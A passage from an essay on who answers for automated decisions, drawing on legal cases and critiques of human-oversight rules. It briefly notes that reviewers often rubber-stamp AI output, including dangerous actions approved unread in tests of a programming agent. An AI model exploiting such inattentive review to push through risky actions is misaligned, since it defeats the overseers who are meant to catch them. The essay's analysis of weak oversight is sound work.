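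This half of the premise therefore looks sound for present systems, but the people behind a system might still be able to answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fairly be blamed for behaviour that nobody could predict or control. But the law already holds people liable for harm they could not predict in detail, for example when they choose to keep a dangerous animal, and a company likewise chooses to use its software.

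The company and its vendor may blame each other for what an AI agent does. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) proposes that the principal is responsible for the agent's actions for as long as she authorises it to act for her, even if the vendor runs the agent and can shut it down. This is a theoretical proposal from an AI company, and courts would have to decide whether to adopt it, but it shows that a responsible party can be identified in advance.

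#### Whether a person must therefore decide

Even if both premises were true, they would establish only that a person must answer for the decision. To conclude that a person must also make it, the argument needs a further premise, that nobody can properly answer for a decision without making it. Under the Carltona principle, however, a minister answers for thousands of decisions that she never saw.

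Requiring a human decision can also hurt the person affected. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian case, the tax office sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter saying that he would owe no interest if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, but the office then demanded the interest. Most of the judges held that the letter did not bind the office, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest.

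A more modest premise is easier to defend, namely that a person can answer for a decision only if they had a real opportunity to prevent it or put it right. If a customer can quickly get a human to reconsider a refused instalment plan, software can make the initial decision, much as Article 22 already allows. Later review is not enough when the harm is immediate. Hutchings describes a 1989 case in which an Ipswich council officer who lacked the authority signed an order giving the council full possession of a man's house. A committee later approved the order, but the Court of Appeal held that the approval came too late because the order had taken effect at once. On this view, a person must make decisions about detention and nuclear weapons before they take effect, and probably decisions about dismissal too, since an employee who wins her job back may have gone months without pay.

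### Committees and fixed rules

Defenders of automated decisions can reply that institutions have always spread responsibility. If a committee votes seven to two to close a school, each of the seven can say that her vote made no difference. If a statute sets the pension age at 67, the clerk who rejects a 66-year-old's application has made no decision, and the legislators never heard of the applicant.

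The law accepts both, but on conditions. In Tower Hamlets, a London borough, an informal group of councillors and officers settled housing policy without the public agendas and minutes required of a proper committee, and the judge called this "a grave abuse of power". Parents who object to the school closure can find out who voted for it and what those people had read, and a pensioner can read the rule and argue against it before the next election.

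A fixed rule can govern how one body uses another's judgement. The Audit Commission, then an English public watchdog, automatically rated a council "weak" if an inspectorate had given its social services no stars. Ealing's council complained that the Commission was merely adopting someone else's findings. The Court of Appeal rejected this complaint in 2005, partly because the inspectorate's method of weighting scores was transparent and objective, so the Commission could be said to have adopted the method as its own.

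By the same reasoning, an official could adopt a published scoring formula and answer for it. It is much harder to see how she could do so with a system trained on past cases if neither she nor its vendor can say what it gives weight to. The comparison with rules therefore works for software that most resembles rules. The comparison with committees is weaker still, because the parts of a neural network can't resign or publish a dissent as committee members can.

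### Reviewers who decide in form only

A rule that requires a human decision achieves little if the human lacks the time or knowledge to make one. Tests of Anthropic's programming agent showed that software users often approve dangerous actions without noticing. European data protection authorities anticipated this problem in their guidelines on Article 22. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than "just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

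In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. He concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. Reviewers may also take the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

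The effect of a review requirement depends largely on what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. Suppose the hardware chain's software flags 40 employees a month for repeated absence, and checking each one against the rota and leave records takes 20 minutes. A personnel officer with two hours can check six. If the rule requires only her approval, she may well approve the other 34 unread. Under a rule like California's, the chain cannot use the software's output against those 34 until somebody has corroborated it. The employer then has to wait if she lacks time, so it has a reason to give her more.

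An employer can still escape the Act by claiming that it did not "primarily" rely on the software because the software was only one factor among several. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the state's labour commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the Act. They will face much the same question as a European court deciding whether a lender draws strongly on a score. They could begin by asking how long each review took and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software.
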